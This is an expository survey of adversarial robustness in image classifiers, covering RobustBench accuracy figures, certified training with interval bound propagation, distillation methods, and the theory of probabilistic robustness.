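RobustBench is a public leaderboard that measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255, from 2024, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under attack. The ordinary network on the same list scores 94.78% and 0%. By this comparison, the robust network loses only 1.1 points of clean accuracy, but attacks still turn its correct answers into wrong ones on a fifth of the test images.

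The comparison understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the robust network is much larger and had far more training data. It is a WideResNet-94-16, which has 94 layers and 16 times the standard width, and its training set included 300 million synthetic images. The ordinary network is a WideResNet-28-10 trained without extra images. A robust network of that smaller design, trained with 20 million synthetic images, has a clean accuracy of 92.44%, which is 2.3 points below the ordinary network, and an accuracy under attack of 67.31%. The loss in clean accuracy is 3.6 points if measured against the 96.0% that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses as the standard figure for this design. It would probably be larger if the ordinary network were also trained with the synthetic images.

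Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained networks in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary ones. The last column below covers only the 90 networks that Bunzel could match with an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

| Image set | Perturbation limit | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.9 points |
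| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel value | 66.61% | 32.12% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel value | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 points |

The typical loss is therefore several times the loss at the top of the leaderboard. The loss also grows with the difficulty of the task. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but divided into 100 classes, and its best entry on RobustBench is 75.22% accurate on clean images and 42.66% accurate under attack.

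ImageNet consists of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The ten most robust ImageNet networks average 77.94% clean accuracy, and the strongest withstand attacks of size 4/255 on nearly 60% of images. The best ordinary network reaches 91.0% clean accuracy, and the median one without extra training data reaches 82.5%. The average loss of 8.5 points that Bunzel reports is probably an underestimate, because the ImageNet baselines come from the original training recipes and improved recipes exist.

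For small Euclidean perturbations, the loss of clean accuracy can almost disappear. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists a CIFAR-10 network with 95.54% clean accuracy and 84.97% accuracy under attack by perturbations of length up to 0.5. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher than the ordinary network's 94.78%, though the robust network is larger.

Combining two networks also recovers some clean accuracy. One leaderboard entry at 8/255 mixes the outputs of a robust WideResNet-70-16 with those of an accurate but fragile ResNet-152, and reaches 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% accuracy under attack. A robust WideResNet-70-16 alone, trained with the same number of synthetic images, reaches 93.25% and 70.69%. The combination gains almost two points of clean accuracy and loses about one point under attack, which suggests that single networks lose more clean accuracy than their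 level of robustness requires.

### More data and larger networks

The leaderboard's older entries show how the loss has shrunk on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Year | Network | Added synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
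| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Three of these networks have the same design, and their clean accuracy rose by eight points between 2020 and 2023. Better training methods may account for some of the rise, but much of it probably came from the synthetic images. The quality of these images seems to matter more than their number. A WideResNet-28-10 from 2021, trained with 100 million synthetic images, has a clean accuracy of 87.50%, while the 2023 network of the same design reaches 92.44% with only 20 million images from a better generator.

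Larger networks mainly improve accuracy under attack. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained networks of three sizes with 100 million synthetic images each. From the smallest network to the largest, accuracy under attack rose from 58.50% to 66.10%, while clean accuracy rose only from 87.35% to 88.74%. This fits the explanation that adversarial training loses clean accuracy partly because it has too few images, which a larger network doesn't fix.

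Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, notes that adversarial training with larger networks and more data takes a lot of computation because each training step includes attacks. With ten attack steps, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained the top CIFAR-10 network, measured how robustness depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they report that earlier leading methods used more computation than their robustness required. Some of the recent progress therefore came from dividing computation better between network size and data.

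Robustness gains from scaling also seem to have a limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises the CIFAR-10 results as robustness rising and then levelling off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer show their original class and fool people too. This figure is an extrapolation, since no network has come close to 90%. If it is right, such images explain some of the best network's failures but not most of them, because that network is still 16 points below the limit.

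### Weak attacks

A weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues show this on 50 CIFAR-10 images with the robust network of Carmon and colleagues. The network has 58% accuracy under a simple attack but 52% under two stronger ones, so the simple attack overstates its robustness on these images by at least six percentage points.

Many published defences have had this problem. According to *RobustBench*, AutoAttack lowered almost all of the originally reported robustness scores. Four networks on the CIFAR-10 list, all published as defences, have clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but withstand AutoAttack on fewer than 2% of images. Such networks have kept their clean accuracy without becoming robust, so they can wrongly suggest that robustness requires almost no loss of accuracy.

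Most attacks follow the slope of the loss, so they can fail when a defence hides the slope. Croce and colleagues therefore generally exclude networks that have zero slopes, give random outputs or solve an optimisation problem for each input. They also accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and RobustBench reports the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

Tailored attacks have reversed some apparent progress near the top of the list. MeanSparse adds a step to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. The table shows three networks with and without this step. The attack in the last column replaces the step with a smooth approximation when it calculates slopes.

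| Image set and network | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three networks seemed to gain one or two points under AutoAttack, but each scored lower than the original network under the tailored attack. Bunzel still names the first of them as the most robust CIFAR-10 network, at 75.28%. For the best-studied networks, errors of this kind amount to a few points, which is too little to account for the overall progress since 2018 but enough to change the order of the leading entries.

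### Interval bound propagation

A proof does not depend on the strength of any attack. To produce networks for which proofs are easier to find, most certified training methods use interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates a lowest and a highest possible value for every number inside the network. A tiny network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, shows how this works for ε = 0.1:

1. The neighbourhood is a box in which x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
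2. The first layer computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. Their centres are 0.9 and 0.1. Each can move by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 in either direction, so a lies between 0.7 and 1.1 and b between −0.1 and 0.3.
3. The next step, called a ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. It leaves a unchanged and puts b between 0 and 0.3.
4. The output is the lead of the correct class over its rival, a − b − 0.5. Its lowest value according to the intervals is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1.

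A positive result would have proved strict robustness. The result is negative, but the network is still strictly robust because its true lowest lead is 0.1. The value a = 0.7 requires x₁ = 0.4, while b = 0.3 requires x₁ = 0.6. IBP combines the two because it keeps a separate interval for each number without tracking that both depend on the same input.

If a layer has weights W and offsets v, and its inputs form a box with centre c and half-widths r, the outputs lie in a box with centre Wc + v and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The calculation takes little more work than running the network twice. But each layer adds to the overestimate, so deeper networks have looser bounds.

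Certified training computes its loss from these bounds. In the example, it would change the weights even though the network already meets the strict standard. The half-widths don't depend on the signs of the weights, so effects that would cancel in the network add up in the bound. Training can keep the boxes small by shrinking weights and combining fewer features, but this also makes the network worse at separating similar classes.

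Tighter bounds usually give worse results when used in training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes one explanation from earlier research, that tighter bounds can jump as the weights change, which makes training harder. IBP bounds change more smoothly, and networks trained with them also develop weights for which the bounds are fairly tight.

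Newer methods therefore keep IBP but use less of it. SABR runs an attack first and then propagates only a small box around the point that the attack has reached. MTL-IBP adds two losses together,

α · (loss from the IBP bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack),

so that α = 1 gives pure IBP training and α = 0 gives adversarial training. Neither method trains on a true upper bound any longer. The proof comes afterwards from a slower program that uses tighter bounds and splits difficult cases into smaller ones, for instance according to whether the value entering a ReLU is positive or negative.

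### Certified accuracy at two radii

These methods have settings, such as α, that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Most researchers publish results for only one setting, so a method can look better only because its developers chose a different balance or searched harder. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared whole trade-off curves. For each method and radius, they tried 300 settings with an automatic search and kept those for which no other setting was better on one accuracy without being worse on the other.

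The table gives one point from each CIFAR-10 curve. All the networks have the same seven-layer design, CNN7, and the researchers trained separate networks for each radius. CROWN-IBP is an older method that combines IBP with tighter bounds.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.40% | 55.54% | 52.59% | 35.09% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.78% | 59.86% | 55.11% | 33.77% |
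| SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.95% | 63.99% | 55.29% | 34.49% |

Increasing the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers SABR's clean accuracy by 27 points and its certified accuracy by 29. The newer methods improve on plain IBP mainly at the smaller radius. There, SABR gains more than ten points of clean accuracy and nearly nine of certified accuracy, so plain IBP's heavy restrictions were reducing both. At 8/255, the newer methods gain at most three points of clean accuracy and no certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

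Some of the accuracy loss in earlier publications came from poor settings. The original CROWN-IBP network for 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 46.29% and a certified accuracy of 33.38%. Better settings raised the same method's clean accuracy by almost nine points and its certified accuracy slightly. One important change was to keep some weight on the ordinary loss during training, a practice later researchers had abandoned.

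The curves also show that gaining the last fraction of a point of certified accuracy can mean losing much more clean accuracy. At 2/255, another SABR setting has a certified accuracy of 64.44%, 0.33 points higher than in the table, but its clean accuracy is 1.8 points lower. Ranking methods by certified accuracy alone therefore encourages researchers to make this trade.

All these figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is customary in the field. When they instead chose settings on a held-out fifth of the training images, the curves were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They attribute the difference to earlier overestimation, though training on fewer images may also have made the networks worse.

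### Robustness without proof

Adversarially trained networks have higher clean accuracy than certified ones and withstand more attacks, but a verification program can prove almost none of their robustness. De Palma (2026) compared the two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using the same CNN7 design for both, in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. The verification program was run on the first 500 test images, for up to ten minutes each.

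| Radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The adversarially trained network has a certified accuracy of 1.2%, but it may also be robust on many of the images that could not be certified. Its strict robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%, and is more likely to be near the top of that range because strong attacks fail. For the certified network, the range is only about 64% to 71%. Certified training makes the network easier to verify, which is different from making it harder to attack.

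Compared with the other network at the same radius, the certified network therefore loses 6.7 points of clean accuracy at 2/255 and 23 points at 8/255 in exchange for provable robustness. Under attack, its accuracy is only 2.6 and 4.8 points lower. Someone who needs protection from known attacks but no proof can avoid most of the accuracy loss from certified training.

The adversarially trained network's 73.26% at 2/255 is also well above the 67.49% limit that Zhang and Sun calculated for this radius, which adds to the doubts about that limit.

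More computing time for the proofs would probably not raise the scores of certified networks much. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 and got the same final CIFAR-10 curves, even though the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

### Learning from robust teachers

De Palma trained the certified networks by distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher) as well as to predict the labels. The teachers were the adversarially trained networks. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, penalises the student when its internal features on a perturbed image differ from the teacher's features on the original. It applies this penalty to both attacked images and IBP bounds, so the student imitates the teacher while remaining easy to verify.

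On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, distillation raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 54.13% to 55.18%, while certified accuracy stayed at about 35%. The gains were larger on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. At 1/255, clean accuracy rose from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%.

Melis and colleagues use the teacher's output probabilities instead of its internal features. Their method, AD-CERT, trains the student to give the same probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original, and adds an ordinary IBP loss. On CIFAR-10, it reaches 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. The student's clean accuracy is still 9.5 points below its teacher's at the smaller radius and almost 20 points below at the larger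 one.

A student network needs to learn from its teacher's behaviour under attack to become robust. In an experiment without IBP, Melis and colleagues trained a student to match a robust teacher only on undisturbed images. At 8/255, the student's clean accuracy was 81.32%, higher than the teacher's, but its accuracy under attack was 0.52%.

Melis and colleagues also ran both distillation methods with the same teacher and verification program. At 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 65.20% and CC-Dist's was 59.80%, although CC-Dist had the higher clean accuracy. De Palma's result for CC-Dist is more than four points higher than theirs, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might narrow the gap.

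Careful tuning may achieve as much as distillation. At 2/255, the SABR network of Kaulen and colleagues reaches 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, both within half a point of CC-Dist. On TinyImageNet, their best MTL-IBP setting reaches 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy, while AD-CERT has almost the same clean accuracy but only 28.19% certified accuracy. De Palma's experiments show that a teacher helps when the other settings stay the same, but nobody has yet compared full trade-off curves with and without a teacher.

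### Limits built into the network

Certified accuracy at 8/255 has stayed near 35% for standard ReLU networks, but SortNet, which uses a different design, does better. In SortNet, no class score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value. If each pixel changes by at most ε, the correct class's score can fall by at most ε and a rival's can rise by at most ε, so a correct class that leads by more than 2ε stays ahead.

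Melis and colleagues list SortNet with 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its certified accuracy is nearly as high as the accuracy of De Palma's adversarially trained network under attack. But at 2/255, SortNet has 67.72% clean and 56.94% certified accuracy, well below the best ReLU networks. The stall at 8/255 therefore seems to come at least partly from the standard design, and SortNet's built-in limit seems to reduce accuracy too much when perturbations are small.

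Similar limits are common for Euclidean perturbations. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends them to networks with billions of parameters and finds that synthetic images improve performance, as they do in adversarial training. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is also wide for this norm. AOL, an earlier network of this kind, has 71.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.0% certified accuracy at a Euclidean length of 108/255, or about 0.42. The best adversarially trained network keeps 84.97% accuracy under attack at the slightly larger length of 0.5.

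## What is gained by letting a few perturbations fail

Letting a network fail on a small share of perturbations has much the same effect as shrinking the neighbourhood in which it must be robust. If the boundary between two classes is flat, a network that may fail on 1% of random perturbations needs to be strictly robust over only a small fraction of the distance those perturbations cover. For images with thousands of pixel values, this fraction is so small that, in theory, most of the loss of accuracy disappears. Tests on real networks broadly support this. But the gain depends on the noise spreading over all directions, and the best-known theorem shows less about clean accuracy than it seems to.

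### Why random noise rarely crosses the boundary

Suppose the boundary near an image x is flat and lies at Euclidean distance r. Let w be the direction, of length 1, that points straight at it. A perturbation δ causes an error if it moves x by more than r in that direction, that is, if

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d > r,

where d is the number of values in the image. An attacker can put the whole perturbation into the direction w, so a length just over r is enough. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction. If each coordinate has standard deviation σ, the sum on the left has variance σ²(w₁² + … + w_d²), which equals σ² because w has length 1. The probability of failure is therefore

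Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations.

For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072 values) with r = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the boundary is five standard deviations away, so noise causes an error about once in 3.5 million draws. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, or about 5.5, which is much longer than the attacker's step of 0.5, but its component towards or away from the boundary is typically only about 0.1.

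The contrast is similar when the limit applies to the change in each pixel value. Suppose all d = 3,072 values matter equally to the classifier. An attacker who changes each value by ε moves the image ε√d towards the boundary, while uniform noise between −ε and ε typically moves it ε/√3. The attacker's move is √(3d) = 96 times as large. An attacker limited to a third of a grey level could therefore cross a boundary that uniform noise of up to 8 grey levels crosses only about once in 30,000 draws.

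Solving the formula for r shows what a tolerance is worth. At most a share ρ of Gaussian perturbations fail if the boundary is at least

σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)

away. In an example from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, σ is 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, which puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23. In three dimensions the noise has a typical length of only 0.17, so a tolerance of 1% still keeps the boundary farther away than most of the noise reaches. In 3,072 dimensions the typical length is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the boundary.

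This advantage depends on how the noise is distributed. If noise of the same total length were spread over only 100 directions, including w, its standard deviation towards the boundary would be 0.55 instead of 0.1. The noise would then cross a boundary at distance 0.5 on 18% of draws instead of one in 3.5 million.

### How flat the boundaries of real networks are

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the formula is only an approximation for them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how curved a boundary can be for the approximation to hold. They consider an attacker who may use only m directions, chosen at random from the d available. For a flat boundary, this attacker needs a step about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker's. With m = 1, the direction is random and the factor is about √d. They prove that nearly the same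 rule holds for a curved boundary if its curvature times r is below roughly 0.2 · m/d.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule by measuring the shortest successful steps for 1,000 images on each of four networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As they reduced m from all directions to a hundredth of them, the average step stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. This is strong evidence that the rule holds for semi-random noise, but not for noise in a single random direction, where the theorem requires a much flatter boundary. Their estimates from two-dimensional slices supported the curvature condition only down to about a thousandth of the directions.

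The results also show that an attacker needs little control over the direction of a perturbation. With r = 0.5 and 3,072 dimensions, an attacker restricted to 31 random directions needs a step of about 5, slightly shorter than random noise with σ = 0.1. Such noise almost never causes an error at this r.

Ford and colleagues tested fully random noise. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used an attack to look for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, σ and the distance to that error were related roughly as they would be if the decision boundary were flat. In one ImageNet example, a network misclassified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. A flat boundary would put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong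 class found an error at 0.024, so the failure rate for one class gives little information about the distance to the others.

Accuracy under noise is a poor guide to the strict robustness of adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the nearest errors were farther away than the noise results predicted, so adversarial training had improved robustness to attacks more than robustness to noise. On MNIST, it improved robustness to small attacks without improving accuracy under noise.

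One link between the standards holds for boundaries of any shape. Ford and colleagues use a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that if a share μ of noisy copies fail, with μ below one half, at least half of all noisy copies lie within

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. Flat boundaries are the best case, because they keep errors as far as possible from typical noisy copies. If 1% of copies fail at σ = 0.1, at least half are within 0.23 of an error. To push that median distance up to 0.5, a network would have to fail on no more than one copy in 3.5 million. A tolerance of 1% therefore leaves room for a network that attackers can easily fool, especially if they start from a noisy image. The theorem does not work in reverse, because a region of errors close to an image can be too small for noise to hit.

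### The theorem for two bell-shaped classes

Robey and colleagues use this geometry to derive a result about accuracy. Their model has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with examples drawn from d-dimensional normal distributions with means μ and −μ and a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. They draw perturbations uniformly from a ball whose radius ε is smaller than the length of μ.

For a linear classifier, the failing perturbations around x form a cap, the part of the ball cut off by the flat boundary. Let v_ρ be the distance from the centre of the ball to a cap that holds a share ρ of its volume. More than ρ of the perturbations fail exactly when x is closer than v_ρ to the boundary or already on the wrong side. Counting errors in this way has the same effect as moving each class mean v_ρ closer to the boundary. If π is the share of examples in class +1, the best linear classifier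 therefore answers +1 when

(x · μ)(1 − v_ρ/‖μ‖) > ½ ln((1 − π)/π),

where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ and x · μ is the sum of the products xᵢμᵢ. Setting v_ρ to 0 gives the best classifier for clean accuracy, and setting it to ε gives the best one for strict robustness.

In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its equator, so even a small cap begins near the centre. Robey and colleagues derive the approximation

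v_ρ ≈ ε · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d.

They conclude that for any fixed ρ above zero, the gap between the best probabilistic error and the Bayes error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, while at ρ = 0 it stays constant as d grows. They find the same pattern in linear regression.

Suppose the classes are equally common, ‖μ‖ = 2 and ε = 1. The error is then Φ(−(2 − v_ρ)).

| Requirement | Dimensions | v_ρ | Lowest error |
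|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without perturbation | Any | 0 | 2.3% |
| At most 1% of perturbations fail | 2 | 0.93 | 14.3% |
| At most 1% fail | 100 | 0.23 | 3.8% |
| At most 1% fail | 3,072 | 0.04 | 2.5% |
| At most one in a billion fails | 3,072 | 0.11 | 2.9% |
| No perturbation fails | Any | 1 | 15.9% |

Letting 1% of perturbations fail removes nearly all of the extra error in 3,072 dimensions, but hardly any in two. In 3,072 dimensions, even letting one in a billion fail removes nearly all of it.

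The jump at ρ = 0 appears only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. In any finite number of dimensions, v_ρ rises smoothly to ε as ρ falls to zero, but the rise comes at extremely small tolerances. With 3,072 dimensions, ρ has to fall to about 10^−194 before v_ρ reaches half of ε. No test could distinguish such a tolerance from zero, so in practice v_ρ behaves as if it jumps.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem keeps ε fixed as the number of dimensions grows, so the noise in each coordinate becomes weaker. In 3,072 dimensions its standard deviation is about 0.018, compared with a natural spread of 1 within each class. Camera noise affects every pixel, so its total length grows with the number of pixels. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ in each coordinate, the boundary must be σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) away in any number of dimensions, so the gap does not shrink. In the example above,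 a tolerance of 1% gives an error of 3.9% at σ = 0.1 and 20% at σ = 0.5. The second error is higher than the error under strict robustness at ε = 1.

Strong noise is also hard for real networks. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.15, or about 38 grey levels. It correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. An ordinary network reached 95% on clean test images.

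### What the theorem shows about clean accuracy

When the classes are equally common, the right-hand side of the decision rule is zero, and the factor containing v_ρ makes no difference. The same classifier is then best under every standard, as with the two bell curves on a line. Its clean error is 2.3% even when the aim is strict robustness, and the 15.9% in the table is its error under attack. Robey and colleagues present their result as the disappearance of a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but their theorem compares robust error with clean error and does not show a loss of clean accuracy.

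Requiring robustness lowers accuracy when one class is more common. The table shows the best linear classifier for each aim when 90% of examples belong to class +1 and the other numbers stay the same.

| Aim | Clean error | Clean error on the rare class | Strict error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 1.2% | 7.3% | 8.7% |
| At most 1% of perturbations fail, 3,072 dimensions | 1.2% | 7.5% | 8.6% |
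| Strict robustness | 1.9% | 18.4% | 7.0% |

Strict robustness brings the classes closer together, which makes x less informative, so the best classifier relies more on the fact that class +1 is common. Its boundary moves towards the rare class, and its clean error on that class more than doubles. Under the probabilistic standard, the best classifier's boundary moves by only about 0.01 and clean error rises by less than 0.001 percentage points. However, this classifier gains little against attackers, since the table shows that its strict error is almost the same as that of the classifier built for clean accuracy.

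In this model, the probabilistic standard avoids a real loss of clean accuracy, but it does so by requiring hardly any change to the classifier. The model leaves out other causes of the loss on real images, such as fragile features and a shortage of data.

### How many training examples are needed

Robey and colleagues also prove a theorem about the shortage of data. For any small tolerance ρ₀, there is a set of classifiers for which learning under the strict standard takes about log₂(1/ρ₀) times as many examples as ordinary learning, while learning at any tolerance from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀ takes about as many as ordinary learning.

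They built the set of classifiers specially for the proof. With ρ₀ = 0.01, it works as follows:

1. Choose eight inputs whose neighbourhoods do not overlap.
2. Give each of the 256 classifiers a different code of eight binary digits.
3. If a classifier's code has a 1 in the third place, mark a tiny patch in the third neighbourhood for that classifier, and do the same for the other places. Each patch takes up at most 0.125% of its neighbourhood.
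4. Let each classifier answer 0 on its own patches and 1 everywhere else.

Suppose the correct answer is 1 for all eight inputs. Under the strict standard, a classifier fails on exactly the inputs where its code has a 1, so the 256 classifiers produce every possible pattern of successes and failures. According to learning theory, the number of examples needed grows with the largest number of inputs on which the classifiers can produce every pattern. At a tolerance of 1%, the patches are too small to count as failures, so all 256 classifiers have the same score.

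This proves that the probabilistic standard can need less data, but not that it does for neural networks. The advantage in the construction is also modest, a factor of about 8 at a tolerance of 1% and about 31 at one in a billion, because it grows only with the logarithm of 1/ρ₀. Robey and colleagues describe the saving as exponential, which the formula does not support.

The advantage also does not hold for every set of classifiers. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) study learners that must choose a classifier from a given set. They prove that some sets are easy to learn from in the ordinary sense but impossible to learn from under the probabilistic loss of Robey and colleagues, however many examples there are. Strict robustness has the same problem, so allowing a few failures does not remove it in general.

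### A ceiling that rises with the tolerance

Class overlap sets an upper limit on strict robustness, and Zhang and Sun (2024) extend this limit to probabilistic robustness in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*. They count an example as a success if the classifier labels it correctly and gives a different label to at most a fraction ρ of its neighbours, where ρ is below one half.

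The ceiling on probabilistically robust accuracy rises with the tolerance ρ, since any classifier that meets a tight tolerance also meets a looser one. It always lies between the ceilings for strict robustness and clean accuracy.

To find out where it lies, consider two examples with different labels that both succeed. At most ρ of the first neighbourhood can have the wrong label, and the same is true of the second. Every point in the region they share has the wrong label for at least one of them, so the shared region can hold at most 2ρ of either neighbourhood's volume. This forces the two examples apart. If the neighbourhood limits the largest change to any value and the perturbations are uniform, their distance must be at least twice

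ε · (1 − (2ρ)^(1/d)).

Yang and colleagues' nearest-input classifier is then strictly robust on all successful examples to any perturbation smaller than this radius. The best probabilistic accuracy at ε therefore cannot exceed the best strict accuracy at this smaller radius.

A tolerance of 10% reduces the radius to 55% of ε in two dimensions and to 0.05% of ε in 3,072 dimensions. If ε is 2 grey levels, the radius in 3,072 dimensions is about a thousandth of a grey level. Strict robustness at that radius is practically the same as clean accuracy, so class overlap limits probabilistic robustness on images hardly any more than it limits clean accuracy.

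Zhang and Sun also make a stronger claim about the best classifier. They argue that it always gives x the label it gives to most of x's neighbours. Since the share of neighbours with a given label changes only gradually from one input to the next, they conclude that every input that passes the probabilistic test is also strictly robust within the smaller radius.

This claim holds for classifiers that follow the vote everywhere, but not for every optimal classifier. A classifier can give wrong answers in a tiny patch right next to an example, where no data ever occur. If the patch fills less than ρ of the neighbourhood, no example's score changes, so the classifier is still optimal. But it disagrees with the vote inside the patch and is not strictly robust at the smaller radius. Following the vote also does not guarantee accuracy, because the votes are the classifier's own predictions.

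Voting still helped in Zhang and Sun's experiments, which tested three training methods on four datasets with a tolerance of 10%. They replaced each network's answer with its most common answer across 100 perturbed copies of the image, which required 100 predictions per image. Probabilistic robust accuracy rose in all twelve cases, by 1.6 percentage points on average. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 76.07% to 81.38% for a network trained on augmented images, but only from 90.63% to 90.77% for one trained with Robey and colleagues' method.

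Their estimated ceilings mostly fit the theory. On the image sets, the ceiling for probabilistic robustness was close to the ceiling for clean accuracy and more than 27 points above the ceiling for strict robustness. On Chan, an artificial two-dimensional dataset with finely mixed classes, the probabilistic ceiling was more than 20 points below the clean ceiling and close to the strict one, as expected when the radius barely shrinks.

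The exact figure for CIFAR-10 is less convincing. Zhang and Sun report that the best network came within 0.2 points of the ceiling, which puts it at about 90.8% for changes of up to 2 grey levels. Robey and colleagues had already reported 91.45% at the same tolerance, even for changes of up to 8 grey levels. Their score does not require the unperturbed image to be classified correctly, but this should make little difference. The estimated ceiling is therefore probably too low, as it seems to be for strict robustness.

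### Misclassified images that count as robust

The difference between the two scores points to a flaw in the original definition. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It Begins with a Boundary*, show that a classifier can misclassify an example and still have a perfect probabilistic score. Suppose a thin spike of the wrong class reaches x but fills less than ρ of x's neighbourhood. The classifier is wrong at x, but the original formula counts x as a success because nearly all perturbed copies get the correct label.

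Their repair counts x as an error if the classifier gets it wrong without perturbation or if more than ρ of its perturbations fail. The total error then has two parts:

clean error + share of examples that are classified correctly but fail on more than ρ of their perturbations.

Strict error splits in the same way, with ρ set to zero and every perturbation counted. Bungert and colleagues interpret the second part as a measure of the boundary's length, weighted by how many examples lie near it. In the balanced example with two bell-shaped classes, the strict error of 15.9% is made up of 2.3% clean error and 13.6% from examples near the boundary. With a tolerance of 1% in 3,072 dimensions, the 13.6% falls to about 0.2%.

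How much the flaw matters depends on the application. If every image that reaches a network contains fresh noise, the network never receives the exact point x, so an error there does no harm. But if some images have almost no noise, the original score can fail to count ordinary mistakes.

The sharp cut-off at ρ may also mean that no best classifier exists. Bungert and colleagues describe a case in which the neighbourhoods of two examples with different labels overlap. Both examples can pass if the classifier divides the overlap into stripes and assigns about half of them to each class. Ever finer stripes work equally well, but they approach a limit in which every point belongs half to each class, and that limit is not a classifier. The usual method of proving that a best classifier exists therefore fails, although the case does not prove that there is none.

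They can prove existence if a smoother penalty replaces the cut-off. Let P be the share of perturbations that fail. Instead of charging nothing up to ρ and the full amount above it, the smoother version charges

min(P/ρ, 1).

With ρ = 0.01, an example on which 0.5% of perturbations fail has a penalty of one half. This penalty equals the average error over the worst 1% of perturbations, which Robey and colleagues' training algorithm is designed to reduce.

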